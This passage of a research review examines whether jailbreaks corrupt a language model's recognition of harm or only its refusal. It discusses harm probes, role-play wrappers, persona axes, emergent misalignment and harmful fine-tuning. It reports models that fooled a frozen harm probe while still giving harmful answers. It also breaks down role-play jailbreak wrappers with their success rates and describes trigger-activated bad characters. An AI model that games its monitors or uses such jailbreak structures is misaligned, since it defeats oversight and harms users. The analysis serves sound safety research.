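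Rotating the harm signal has a different effect. If the signal turns by an angle $\theta$ away from a frozen probe, and the two groups of activations form round clouds of equal spread, the probe's distance $d'$ is multiplied by $\cos\theta$. In the example, a 60° turn would lower the frozen probe's AUROC to 0.92. A 90° turn would lower it to 0.5, even though a refitted probe would still reach 0.998.

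In real models, probes seem to keep working when the harm direction rotates moderately. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat version and a version trained on reasoning text from a stronger model. The harm direction had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUROC.

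Cut-offs were much more fragile, even when the model stayed the same. Tsatsos set a cut-off that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another collection, OR-Bench. A probe can therefore have a low catch rate without any attack. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* reports a similar failure of fixed cut-offs after harmful fine-tuning.

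A high AUROC can also hide weak detection when nothing has shifted. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), a probe on a small Qwen model had an AUROC of 0.975. At a cut-off that flagged only 1% of harmless requests, it caught only 65% of harmful ones, because a few harmless requests scored very high.

### Training a model against its own harm probe

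A shift like the one in the example happened in an attempt to make models safer. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* used harm probes as the training signal. The starting models were Llama 3 8B Instruct with its refusal direction removed and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which its developers never trained to refuse. Both readily help with harmful requests.

The team fitted the probes on 750 harmful and 750 benign answers from BeaverTails, a labelled collection, so these probes measure harm in the answer and not in the request. Training ran for up to 50 steps. At each step, the model wrote answers to eight harmful and eight harmless prompts, and the probe scored every token of each answer at layer 19. With a single probe, the training loss is

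$$L = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \max(0,\, 1 + z(h_t)) + \beta L_{\text{KL}}$$

Here $T$ is the set of answer tokens, and $z(h_t)$ is the probe's score for token $t$, with positive scores meaning harm. The first term reaches zero only when every token scores −1 or lower. The second, weighted by $\beta$, penalises drift from the original model on ordinary answers, and neither term refers to refusal.

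The team compared a frozen probe with one they updated for 2,000 small steps after each change to the model and one they retrained from scratch each time. They also tried a non-linear detector made of 16 probes, which flags a token if any of them does. They computed the harm scores below on 40 prompts using StrongREJECT, a 0-to-1 measure of how much real help an answer gives with a harmful request.

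| Training signal | Mistral: harm score | Mistral: refitted AUROC | Llama: harm score | Llama: refitted AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| One probe, frozen | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| One probe, updated | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| One probe, retrained | 0.09 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 16 probes, frozen | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 16 probes, updated | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.87 |
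| 16 probes, retrained | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.86 |

When trained against a frozen probe, the models learned to satisfy the probe's formula without changing their behavior much. The probe loss fell to zero, but the answers stayed harmful. As in the worked example, the scores of harmful and benign answers dropped together until the harmful ones crossed the cut-off, and the two groups remained separable throughout. The refitted probes show that the models still had the harm signal, but it had moved.

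An updated probe tracks changes in the activations, so a simple shift is no longer enough to fool it. The single probe's direction rotated by up to about 90° during training, and the model's help with harmful requests fell sharply. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* describes the same contrast, but it is apparently an earlier account of the same project, so it hardly counts as independent confirmation. It reports that the harm signal survives at every layer, whereas the later account reports that retraining the probe from scratch made harm harder to detect at some late layers.

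The safer models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful prompts. Instead, they changed the subject, gave instructions with no usable content, or produced garbled text, which was especially common in Mistral. When asked for a bomb tutorial, one trained Llama model described a "bomb" as an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas.

The fajita recipe does not show that the model's recognition of harm was corrupted, although the model responds as if it had misread the request. The probes measured only the answer, and the team did not test whether the request still registered as harmful. The model also still answered ordinary questions about as well as before, so it presumably could still distinguish them from the requests it had to deflect.

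The refitted AUROCs also need some caution, because the team computed them on a fixed set of labelled answers. They show that the altered models still separate harmful from benign text written by someone else. In one harmless dessert recipe from a trained model, a fresh probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The team takes this as a sign that the harmful concept remains detectable, but it could equally mean that the probe responds to the word itself.

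The new safety was also uneven. Removing the refusal direction barely affected the models trained with updated probes, as expected, since they rarely refused anyway. But further training on 400 harmless conversations raised the harm score of the Llama model trained with 16 updated probes from 0.09 to 0.83. The ordinary safety-trained Llama stayed at about 0.12 after the same training.

### Probes that learn the wording

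*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether harm probes detect harm at all. The probes read the last token of each prompt in seven chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They learned to distinguish harmful prompts from everyday instructions, which came from the Alpaca dataset, and were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same collections.

The probes' accuracy fell, often sharply, on datasets they had not been trained on. Wang and colleagues report drops of 15 to 99 percentage points, but their table includes drops as small as 4. Accuracy fell by 4 to 21 points on Dolly, another set of harmless instructions, and by 56 to 99 points on HarmBench and AdvBench, two sets of harmful requests. One probe on Gemma 3 27B flagged none of the HarmBench requests.

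This collapse is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of it could be a threshold shift between collections, like the one Tsatsos found. Each unfamiliar collection contained only harmful or only harmless prompts, so accuracy here means the share of prompts that fell on the right side of a fixed cut-off. In the worked example, the same measure fell from 98% to 16% even though only the probe's cut-off was wrong.

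Wang and colleagues' experiments on wording are better evidence. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests while keeping the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these harmless requests. When GPT-4o rephrased harmless requests from two of the collections, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes had evidently learned the usual form of harmful requests. A classifier that only counted words, with no access to the model, was also 84% to 100% accurate on familiar collections.

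When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models themselves to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, the models correctly classified at least 96% of those in HarmBench and AdvBench, the collections on which the probes had failed. A probe can therefore miss harm that the model can identify.

Probes can even succeed on a model that has learned almost nothing. In an exploratory post on the forum LessWrong, Maruyama and Pace studied 39 checkpoints (copies saved during training) of the open model OLMo 3 7B. At each checkpoint, they computed difference-of-means directions for seven categories of harmful prompts, again using Alpaca for the harmless prompts. The AUROC was already about 0.9 or higher at the earliest checkpoints, including one near the start of training.

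Early in training, the model's parameters are close to random and it cannot understand a sentence. But even a random network gives different words different activations, so a linear probe can pick out words that tend to mark a prompt as harmful. When Maruyama and Pace had a language model rewrite the test prompts with the same meaning but different vocabulary, the early AUROC fell to between about 0.6 and 0.8. It rose unevenly as training went on, as one would expect if the model was gradually learning what the prompts meant.

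They also used the directions to steer the finished chat model. The earliest directions either produced incoherent text or had no reliable effect on refusals, and steering began to work only with directions from about 100,000 training steps onward. A probe can therefore have a near-perfect AUROC long before its direction is useful for steering. They also repeated the analysis 20 times with shuffled labels. The average AUROC was 0.51, close to the expected 0.5, but single runs at late checkpoints could be high or low by chance.

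### Harmless requests that look harmful

Better tests use harmless examples that resemble the harmful ones. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) assembled 450 pairs of requests on the same topic and in a similar form, one asking for harmful help and the other for legitimate work, such as deploying malware and analysing it during an authorised investigation. Across five models, probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca had AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999 on broad test data, but 0.701 to 0.860 on the main set of 70 pairs.

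The old cut-offs did even worse. They still caught at least 94% of the harmful requests in the pairs, but they also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. The probes had mostly learned to detect dangerous topics.

Schwarz then trained new probes on the pairs themselves in three of the models, and these probes reached AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.995 on held-out pairs. The activations had therefore contained the distinction, but the first probes had learned something else. Schwarz used no jailbreaks here, so the first probes clearly failed without any attack on recognition. However, classifiers that counted words reached about 0.95 after training on the same pairs, so the new probes may also have relied partly on wording.

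Some evidence suggests that probes detect more than wording. XSTest contrasts requests such as "How can I kill a person?" with harmless ones such as "How can I kill a Python process?" Tsatsos tested probes on XSTest prompt types that were absent from their training data. The probes had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. But on OR-Bench their advantage shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, and they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded alarming.

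The choice of harmless examples also matters in a dispute about why models refuse fewer harmful requests when they are translated into languages with little training data. Aziz and colleagues found that a harm direction taken from well-resourced languages still separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly in these languages. They concluded that the harm representation was intact and that the cut-off for refusal was badly placed. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, repeated the comparison with easy harmless prompts and with harder ones from XSTest.

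In Qwen2.5-7B, a harm probe trained on English had an AUROC of 0.977 on easy Amharic examples and 0.561 on hard ones. From easy to hard examples, the AUROC fell from above 0.99 to about 0.79 in Swahili and Telugu but hardly changed in French and Spanish. Balani and Panda conclude that the harm representation itself degrades. They show that poor translation does not fully explain the pattern, though Amharic also had the worst translations.

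A badly placed threshold cannot fully explain Balani and Panda's result, because AUROC does not depend on a threshold. But the result does not show that the model lost its recognition of harm. Balani and Panda never trained a probe on the translated prompts, so the harm signal in Amharic might lie along a different direction. Training a probe on those prompts would help settle this.

### Why shallow probes weaken both accounts

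The execution-failure account relies on probes that still register harm when a model complies. A probe that responds only to the word "bomb" will register harm under any jailbreak that leaves the word in place. The recognition-corruption account relies on probes that stop registering harm, and the same probe will stop whenever a disguise replaces the word. A shallow probe could therefore produce evidence for either account without measuring recognition.

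A word detector could reproduce some of the differences between jailbreaks. A persona prompt usually leaves the harmful request in plain words, while a code disguise breaks it up or rewrites it. The detector would give a high reading for the persona prompt and a low one for the code disguise, which is roughly what Chua and colleagues found with DAN and CodeAttack.

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tried to find out what such readings contain. They used 15 chat models and 38 ways of reading their activations. To check whether a reading followed harm or refusal, they looked at prompts that one model refused and another answered. For models $A$ and $B$, they computed

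$$\Pi_{AB} = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1$$

Here $\pi_{AB}$ is the chance that, among these prompts, one that $A$ refused scores higher in $A$ than one that $A$ answered, and $\pi_{BA}$ is the same for $B$. $\Pi_{AB}$ is zero if both models' scores reflect only the prompt, since the two chances then sum to 1, and positive if each score follows its own model's decisions. A direct measure of each model's readiness to refuse gave values of 0.45 to 0.49.

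The reading at the end of the request was largely independent of the model's refusals, while the reading just before the answer followed them. This supports Zhao and colleagues' claim that the two positions carry different signals. But on reworded prompts, their detector, Latent Guard, which uses the earlier position, was worse at ranking harm than a word-count classifier in every model. Better probes at that position only matched a classifier built on a separate model's summary of the text.

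The later position gave better detection, catching 44% of harmful prompts against 32% for the models' own refusals, with the same number of false alarms. But the gain followed the refusal decision, and some of it came from unusually worded refusals that the automatic labelling had missed. So the only signal with an advantage over reading the text was not independent of refusal. This weakens the idea that models recognise much more about harm than they act on. The signal that was independent of refusal only tied with a text classifier, but this does not prove that the probe reads only wording, because a model that recognised harm could classify many prompts the same way.

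What a probe can detect also depends on what the model is doing when its activations are read. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction after each prompt asking the model to classify it, then read the activations at that instruction. This raised the average AUROC by up to about 4 points on datasets the probe was not trained on. The meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign". They do not claim that their probe detects true harmfulness.

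The effect is modest, but it makes it harder to conclude from a probe whether the model recognised harm. Harm may be easier to find in the activations when something prompts the model to classify its input than when the model is just answering. A weak reading from an ordinary prompt may therefore underestimate the model's ability to recognise harm. If a strong reading follows a classification instruction, it may overestimate how much harm the model recognised while complying.

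Steering avoids part of the problem, because it tests how a direction affects the model. Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction made a model say that a harmless request could cause harm, but a direction that stood only for dangerous topics might do the same. The test would be more convincing on pairs like Schwarz's, where both requests concern the same dangerous topic and only one asks for help in doing harm.

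## Whether personas change how a request is judged

A persona prompt tells a model to answer as someone else, such as a film villain or a military officer. Chua and colleagues found that DAN, a well-known persona prompt, lowered the refusal signal and left the harm signal in place. Other personas might work differently, because they change the context in which a model reads a request.

People judge a request partly by who is asking and why. A question about picking locks is routine in a locksmithing class but alarming from a stranger at the door. Likewise, a model playing a security analyst might register a request for an attack plan as ordinary office work, and so recognise no harm to refuse. That would count as corrupted recognition, because the request is the same and only an invented role has changed. On the execution-failure account, the model registers as much harm as it would without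 the role, but the role makes that recognition less likely to lead to refusal.

If the persona hypothesis is right, surrounding a request with a persona should lower the request's harm signal, and should lower it more when the model complies.

### Taking role-play prompts apart

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* tests this with matched prompts. The team took harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench and hand-wrote a benign counterpart for each, keeping the topic, grammatical form and kind of output requested. They placed both versions in four role-play prompts, or wrappers, which cast the model as a professional in a field such as military intelligence or historical research. Without a wrapper, the four models refused 41% to 99.4% of the harmful requests, depending on the model and benchmark. With a wrapper, they refused 0% to 10.4%, averaged over the wrappers.

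Each wrapper has three parts. The persona says who the model is and what its assignment is, the scenario frames the request, and a suffix after the request sets the task and the rules for the answer. The team tested all eight combinations. These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B:

| Parts present | Harmful answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
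| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Suffix | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and suffix | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and suffix | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

Of the prompt's three parts, the persona had the smallest effect on its own, raising the rate of harmful answers by about 4 percentage points. It added 31 points when the scenario was already present, and 14 when both other parts were. The name "persona jailbreak" is therefore slightly misleading, because the framing and the instructions account for much of the effect.

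The smaller differences are unreliable because the AI judge that labelled the answers marked about 16% of them as uncertain. In the analysis that includes a fourth model, Qwen3-14B, the persona's contribution beyond that of the scenario and the suffix could disappear or even reverse if enough of the doubtful labels were wrong. The large effects of the scenario and the suffix on each other would remain.

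### The contrast at the request and at the start of the answer

To see what the wrappers did inside the models, the team averaged the activations for the harmful requests and subtracted the average for their benign counterparts. Without a wrapper this gives a reference contrast $r$, and with a wrapper it gives a second contrast $\delta$. The projection score is the share of the reference that remains:

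$$\rho = \frac{\langle \delta,\, r \rangle}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

A score of 1 means the contrast is as strong as before along its original direction, and 0 means none of it is left there. The team computed one score over the tokens of the request and another over the template tokens that introduce the answer. Zhao and colleagues read harm and refusal in roughly the same places, except that they used only the last token of the request, while the first score averages over the whole request.

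The team kept only requests that a model refused without a wrapper, and separated those it then answered from those it went on refusing. On AdvBench, in the last quarter of the layers, the scores were:

| Model | Request, model stopped refusing | Request, model still refused | Answer start, model stopped refusing | Answer start, model still refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
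| Gemma-2-9B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.76 | none | 0.07 | none |

At least three-quarters of the contrast survived at the request, and the score there barely depended on whether the attack worked. In Gemma and Qwen2.5 it was slightly higher when the model complied, the opposite of what the persona hypothesis predicts. Little of the contrast was left at the start of the answer, though two to three times as much remained when the model still refused as when it complied. This pattern, which the study calls safety-relay attenuation, is what one would expect if the models still recognised the harm but that recognition did not reach whatever produces the refusal.

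Earlier studies mostly measured successful jailbreaks, so the comparison with failed attempts is valuable. But it rests on few cases for some wrappers. With the academic wrapper, Llama still refused only four requests and Gemma refused none. The gap at the start of the answer remained when the team repeated the comparison with one shared reference contrast and without the sparsest groups. The same pattern appeared in Llama-3.1-70B and with the team's automatically generated role-play prompts.

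The main comparison is also confounded, because the plain prompts included a short system message that the wrapped ones lacked. But Gemma's template doesn't accept system messages, and its scores look similar to the other models'.

The low scores where the answer begins are weaker evidence than they seem, because about 70% of the contrast was missing there even when the model refused. A weak contrast at that point is evidently not enough to make a model comply. It may, however, explain why He and colleagues found that nested fiction looks safe in a model's internal activations. They measured at the last token of the prompt, where this study's results also suggest there would be little contrast.

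### What an average contrast can hide

A score of 0.80 is an average, so it could mean that every request kept four-fifths of its contrast, or that four-fifths of the requests kept all of theirs and the rest kept none. In the second case, the model would have failed to recognise the harm in one request out of five.

A more serious problem is that subtraction removes any effect the wrapper has equally on both groups. If a persona made all requests seem more acceptable, lowering the harm scores of harmful and benign requests by the same amount, harmful requests could fall on the harmless side of a fixed cut-off. The projection score could not detect this threshold shift because the contrast between the groups would stay the same.

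The contrast survives at the request partly because of how the models are built, as the study notes. Activations depend only on earlier text, so a suffix after the request cannot alter the request's activations, even if it changes how the model reads the whole prompt. The persona and the opening of the scenario come before the request and could alter them. But if a model reconsidered the request in light of the whole wrapper, the change could appear only after the request, where the contrast weakens. The weaker contrast at the start of the answer may therefore reflect a late change of judgement as well as a failure to act on an unchanged one.

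Wording is another possible explanation. A harmful request and its benign counterpart differ in at least a few words, and the request score is an average that includes those words. A model that registered only the different words would still show much of the contrast between the two requests inside any wrapper. The study does not claim otherwise, and it warns that the size of the contrast does not measure what share of the harm information a probe could recover.

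### Edits that bring the refusal back

The team also tried to undo the wrappers' effect by adding $\alpha(r - \delta)$, at one layer, to the activations of the tokens that introduce the answer, where $r$ and $\delta$ are the contrasts at that position. Setting $\alpha = 1$ restores the average contrast that the wrapper removed. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best setting restored refusal in 100% of cases for all four wrappers on both collections. The best settings restored between 71% and 100% in Qwen2.5 and between 76% and 100% in Gemma. Results in Qwen3 were erratic. On AdvBench, the edit raised refusals by 99 percentage points for one wrapper and 0.2 for another.

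These are the best results from a search over layers and strengths, tested on the same requests that supplied the contrasts, and the study calls them exploratory. The best strengths for refusal in these models were mostly between 1.5 and 3, so the edits usually added more than the wrapper had removed.

Restoring refusal this way shows that the state just before the answer controls refusal, and that a role-playing model can still refuse. It is much weaker evidence about how the model judged the request. Arditi and colleagues had already made models refuse harmless requests by adding a direction, so a vector that restores refusal need not restore any judgement of harm. In a related experiment, the team shifted activations towards their average when the scenario was absent. Harmful answers fell, but refusals of benign requests rose by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. The same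 kind of edit for the persona part changed harmful answers by less than 4 points in Llama and the two Qwen models, and cut them by 16 points in Gemma.

A more targeted edit worked better in Llama-3.1-8B. It replaced the outputs of three attention heads at one layer with their outputs from the same request without the scenario. Harmful answers fell by 56 percentage points on 258 requests, and refusals of benign requests rose by only 0.4 points. However, only 14% of the answers to benign requests were useful before the edit, so there was little good behaviour for it to damage.

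The team suspected that these heads distinguish a request to carry out an activity from a request to analyse it. Their test of this idea is the closest the study comes to testing whether context changes how the model interprets a request. Moving the heads' outputs from "carry out" prompts into "analyse" prompts cut the rate of harmful answers by 44 to 59 points. But swaps between different "analyse" wordings also lowered the rate by 12.5 points in one case and raised it by 25 in another. The heads therefore respond at least partly to wording, and it is unclear what else they respond to.

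The role-play study suggests that prompted personas cause execution failure, where the model recognises the harm but doesn't refuse. I put more weight on the comparison between successful and failed attacks than on the restored refusals, but neither rules out a change in what the model counts as acceptable.

### What a role-playing model represents as true

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) examines whether playing a character changes a model's beliefs. The study used 15 characters with outdated views, such as Charles Darwin and a generic Victorian spiritualist. For each character, it compared false claims the character would have believed (in Darwin's case, that an invisible ether carries light) with false claims the character would have rejected.

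They applied truth probes, trained on 800 true and 800 false statements, to the models. They rescaled the scores so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Their paper uses "belief" as shorthand for these scores and for how firmly a model stands by a claim.

Some models got their character from a prompt or from biographical questions and answers placed in the conversation. Others got it from fine-tuning on 300 answers in the character's voice, or from Open Character Training, a longer procedure that also trains the model on descriptions of itself as the character. For comparison, the team used emergently misaligned models, which they had fine-tuned on bad medical advice. The results for Llama 3.3 70B were:

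| Training | Shift of false claims towards "true" | Stands by the claim when challenged | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The first two rows cover claims the character would have believed. In the last row, the shift covers claims that deny historical atrocities or praise the people behind them, and the other two figures cover many kinds of false claims.

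When prompted to play a character, Llama answered questions about its identity in character every time, but its truth scores changed little. For all 15 characters, though, the scores of false claims that the character would have believed fell less than those of false claims it would have rejected. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that role-play changes what a model says far more than what it represents as true, and that emergent misalignment changes both.

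The gap between character training and emergent misalignment is narrower than it appears in the table. The 0.12 figure comes from layer 30, but the team measured the misaligned model at layer 56. At that layer, Open Character Training raised claims the character would have believed by 0.20 relative to claims it would have rejected.

The team refitted the probes for each fine-tuned model because training can rotate the direction along which a model separates true from false. In the misaligned Llama, the refitted probe had a cosine of 0.58 with the original, an angle of about 55°. Since a refitted probe may learn something other than truth, the team also scored the misaligned models with the original probe. This made the shift larger, raising it from 0.29 to 0.48 for denials of atrocities in Llama, so rotation alone does not explain the result.

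In Llama, the original probe worked well on chat-formatted text at layer 56 but no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. It had seemed good enough for prompted characters because prompts don't change a model's parameters, but they do change its activations. Some of the paper's supporting results come from layer 30 and are therefore less reliable.

Whether a statement is true is also a separate question from whether it is harmful, since working bomb instructions are accurate and the false claim that Paris is in Germany is harmless. A model playing a character could therefore represent every fact correctly and still register the character's crimes as acceptable. A role may well change a model's sense of what is true less easily than its sense of what is acceptable, because a role gives the model no new evidence about light or the ether, whereas the acceptability of a request does depend on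 context.

The misaligned models offer a partial check, because the team also scored claims that endorse violence or crime. In Llama, those claims moved towards "true" by only 0.03 and 0.07. In Qwen 2.5 14B, they moved by 0.16 and 0.21, but factual errors also moved by 0.11. The claims closest to a judgement of harm were therefore not the ones that changed most. When challenged, the misaligned models also stood by false claims of every kind, including harmless ones about geography, so this behaviour is weak evidence about harm in particular.

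### The axis that tracks who is speaking

In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues looked for the persona itself in models' activations. They had three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each. They then averaged the activations over the tokens of each role's answers. The main dimension along which these averages varied ran from roles that resemble the models' default helpful assistant to fantastical ones such as bards and leviathans. They defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation for the default assistant minus the average for all the roles.

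Position on this axis is related to safety. On a set of persona jailbreaks, the models gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, against 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without a persona. Steering towards the assistant end lowered the rate considerably. Lu and colleagues then built a milder intervention, which acts only when a model strays too far from its usual position:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

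Here $h$ is the activation at a token, $v$ is the axis and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed along it. The edit raises any activation below $\tau$ to $\tau$ and leaves the rest unchanged. Applying it at several layers of Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability.

Lu and colleagues built the axis from the model's own answers, and it measures how far the model's persona is from the assistant, not how the model judges a request. When they had a model play a role for one turn and then asked it a harmful question, roles farther from the assistant tended to give more harmful answers, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But this distance does not measure malice, since angels and demons were about equally far from the assistant and the demons gave more harmful answers.

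Models steered towards the assistant seldom refused and mostly answered the question harmlessly. In one example, a model playing an eco-extremist suggested sabotage when asked how to disrupt businesses that damage the environment, while the steered model suggested boycotts. That question is not plainly harmful, and a model without the extremist persona would probably have given a decent answer. Persona jailbreaks of this kind fit neither account in the dispute well, because the persona supplied the harmful intent and the question itself contained little harm for the model to recognise or refuse.

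### Characters that come from training

Fine-tuning can give a model a persona that, unlike a prompted one, doesn't depend on the prompt, and OpenAI researchers think this is how emergent misalignment happens. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in fields such as health and car maintenance, and it began to recommend crimes in answer to unrelated questions.

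To find out what had changed in the misaligned versions of GPT-4o, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, few of which are active at once. Of about 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most and steered the model with each. Ten had especially strong effects, and the strongest was a "toxic persona" feature that responds to the speech of morally dubious characters. The original GPT-4o misbehaved when they added this feature, and the misaligned versions behaved better when they subtracted it. The feature's activity also rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, a level at which the team's tests detected no misalignment.

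Wang and colleagues (not the group that tested harm probes on reworded requests) also found that the feature responds strongly to jailbreaks that ask for a persona, so prompted and trained-in personas may share some internal mechanisms. But the feature, like the Assistant Axis, describes a speaker. The team measured it on 44 test prompts, many of them harmless, such as a request for ways to make money quickly. A model that suggests robbing a bank in reply has not misjudged a harmful request, because the request was harmless. Steering with the feature also produced more illegal suggestions without more factual errors, so malice can increase in GPT-4o without an increase in false beliefs.

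Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, treat character as what fine-tuning teaches. They use "character" for a lasting disposition and "persona" for what shows in a given conversation. They kept the users' questions fixed and trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on answers from a model told to be evil, to be sycophantic or to make things up. Training on the evil answers produced strong misalignment and left scores on a test of general knowledge almost unchanged. Training on Wang and colleagues' examples of wrong advice produced almost no misalignment and lowered those scores.

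That last result is odd, because the same kind of data had made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and bad medical advice had worked on a Qwen model of the same size in the belief study. Differences in training or grading may explain it. Either way, the experiment shows that training a model on a bad character can change it more than training it on bad information, but it doesn't show how such a model judges a harmful request.

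Su and colleagues also trained models to show a character only when a short trigger precedes the question. Trait scores rose sharply when the trigger was present and otherwise stayed near normal. They report that prompts matching a trained character jailbreak the model more easily, and that the internal representations of trained, triggered and prompted characters overlap. A persona prompt may therefore affect a model with a matching character quite differently from how it affects the ordinary chat models in the role-play study.

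For ordinary chat models, direct evidence shows that a prompted role leaves most of the harm contrast at the request intact, with the gaps described above. None of these studies measured this for trained-in characters. The truth probes show that some training changes a model's representations, but the amount varies greatly. Fine-tuning on 300 answers in character left the truth direction close to where it had been, while Open Character Training rotated it further than emergent misalignment did in the same Llama model. Misaligned models' ratings of their own harmfulness are separate evidence, since they concern what the models state. A trigger offers an unusually clean way to test recognition, because the same model can be given the same harmful request with its bad character switched on or off. Su and colleagues, however, used triggers only with questions that did not explicitly ask for anything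 unsafe, and scored only the answers.

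## Fine-tuning on harmful examples: what models still tell apart

Training on as few as ten harmful examples can stop a safety-trained model from refusing. Zhao and colleagues concluded that such training has little effect on the model's judgement of harm. An earlier study found that one kind of harmful training damaged this judgement and another did not.

### Ten examples of two kinds

Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *No Two Devils Alike*, compared two ways of fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat, each with ten examples. One set paired explicitly harmful instructions with answers that carried them out. The other gave the model a new identity and taught it to introduce itself at the start of each answer. Either set was enough to undo the safety training, raising GPT-4's average rating of answers to harmful requests from nearly 1 to about 4.5 on a scale of 1 to 5. Leong and colleagues then picked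 versions of the two models with similar ratings, so that internal differences would not simply reflect different amounts of misbehaviour.

To see what had changed, they used a frozen probe, a method they call cross-model probing. They wrote 110 short harmful instructions and added 110 harmless ones from Alpaca. With half of this collection, they computed a difference-of-means direction $d^{\ell}$ at each layer $\ell$, reading the last token of the prompt. The probe's output for a new prompt is

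$$p^{\ell}(x) = \sigma\left(d^{\ell} \cdot x\right)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The direction $d^{\ell}$ always comes from the original model, while the activations $x$ can come from any of the three. The probe therefore works on a fine-tuned model only if harmful and harmless prompts still differ along the original direction.

In the original model, the probe separated the two groups well from about layer 14 to the top of the network. After identity shifting, its results at every layer were nearly the same as before. After training on explicit harm, the probe still worked well in the middle layers, but its performance dropped sharply above layer 19. This result was the first evidence that fine-tuning can damage recognition. Leong and colleagues concluded that explicit-harm training disrupts the harm signal as it passes through the upper layers.

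However, the signal that faded may have been refusal. Zhao and colleagues later found that activations at the last token of the prompt, which belongs to the chat template, cluster by how the model responds to the request. Leong and colleagues had traced the signal using 55 harmful requests and near-identical harmless versions. Information about the harmful words reached the last token at about layer 14 and became a refusal signal in later layers. They also found that explicit-harm training reduced how strongly components in layers 18 to 23 promoted words such as "Sorry", and the probe began to fail in the same range. Leong and colleagues' definition of recognition includes turning signs of harm into a refusal signal, so a loss of refusal would count as damaged recognition.

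A frozen probe also can't show whether the harm signal disappeared or moved to another direction. I suspect a refitted probe would have done better in the upper layers, because hand-written harmful instructions and everyday Alpaca requests are easy to tell apart from their wording alone.

The identity-shifting result is a fairly clear case of execution failure. The model complied about as readily as the other fine-tuned model, but the probe detected harm as well as it had before fine-tuning. When Leong and colleagues began the answers with the opening of a refusal, both models still often went on to write unsafe content. Even a 50-token opening only halved how often this happened. The identity-shifted model was worse at completing refusals, even though fine-tuning had damaged only the other model's harm signal.

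They also measured how far each kind of training moved the activations. Training on explicit harm moved the activations of harmful prompts much farther than those of harmless prompts, while identity shifting moved both by similar distances. They inferred that identity shifting moves activations at right angles to the harm direction. The distances don't support this inference, because they don't measure direction. A shift that lowered every prompt's harm score by the same amount would also move both groups equally and leave the ranking of prompts unchanged.

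### Six models after a hundred examples

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* repeated the frozen-probe test on a much larger scale in October 2026. The team fine-tuned six safety-trained models on 5 to 100 harmful examples, with three training runs for each amount. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters and came from the Llama, OLMo, Qwen and Yi families. Before fine-tuning, they refused at least 91% of AdvBench requests. After 100 examples, they refused at most 6%, and a separate safety classifier rated 84% to 98% of their answers unsafe.

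The test prompts were harder to separate by wording than those in most earlier work. The team took 200 harmful and 200 benign prompts from a single collection, PKU-SafeRLHF, because a classifier that uses only the words can separate AdvBench from Alpaca with an AUROC of 0.992. The same kind of classifier reached only about 0.84 on the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts. The frozen probes read the last token at four depths.

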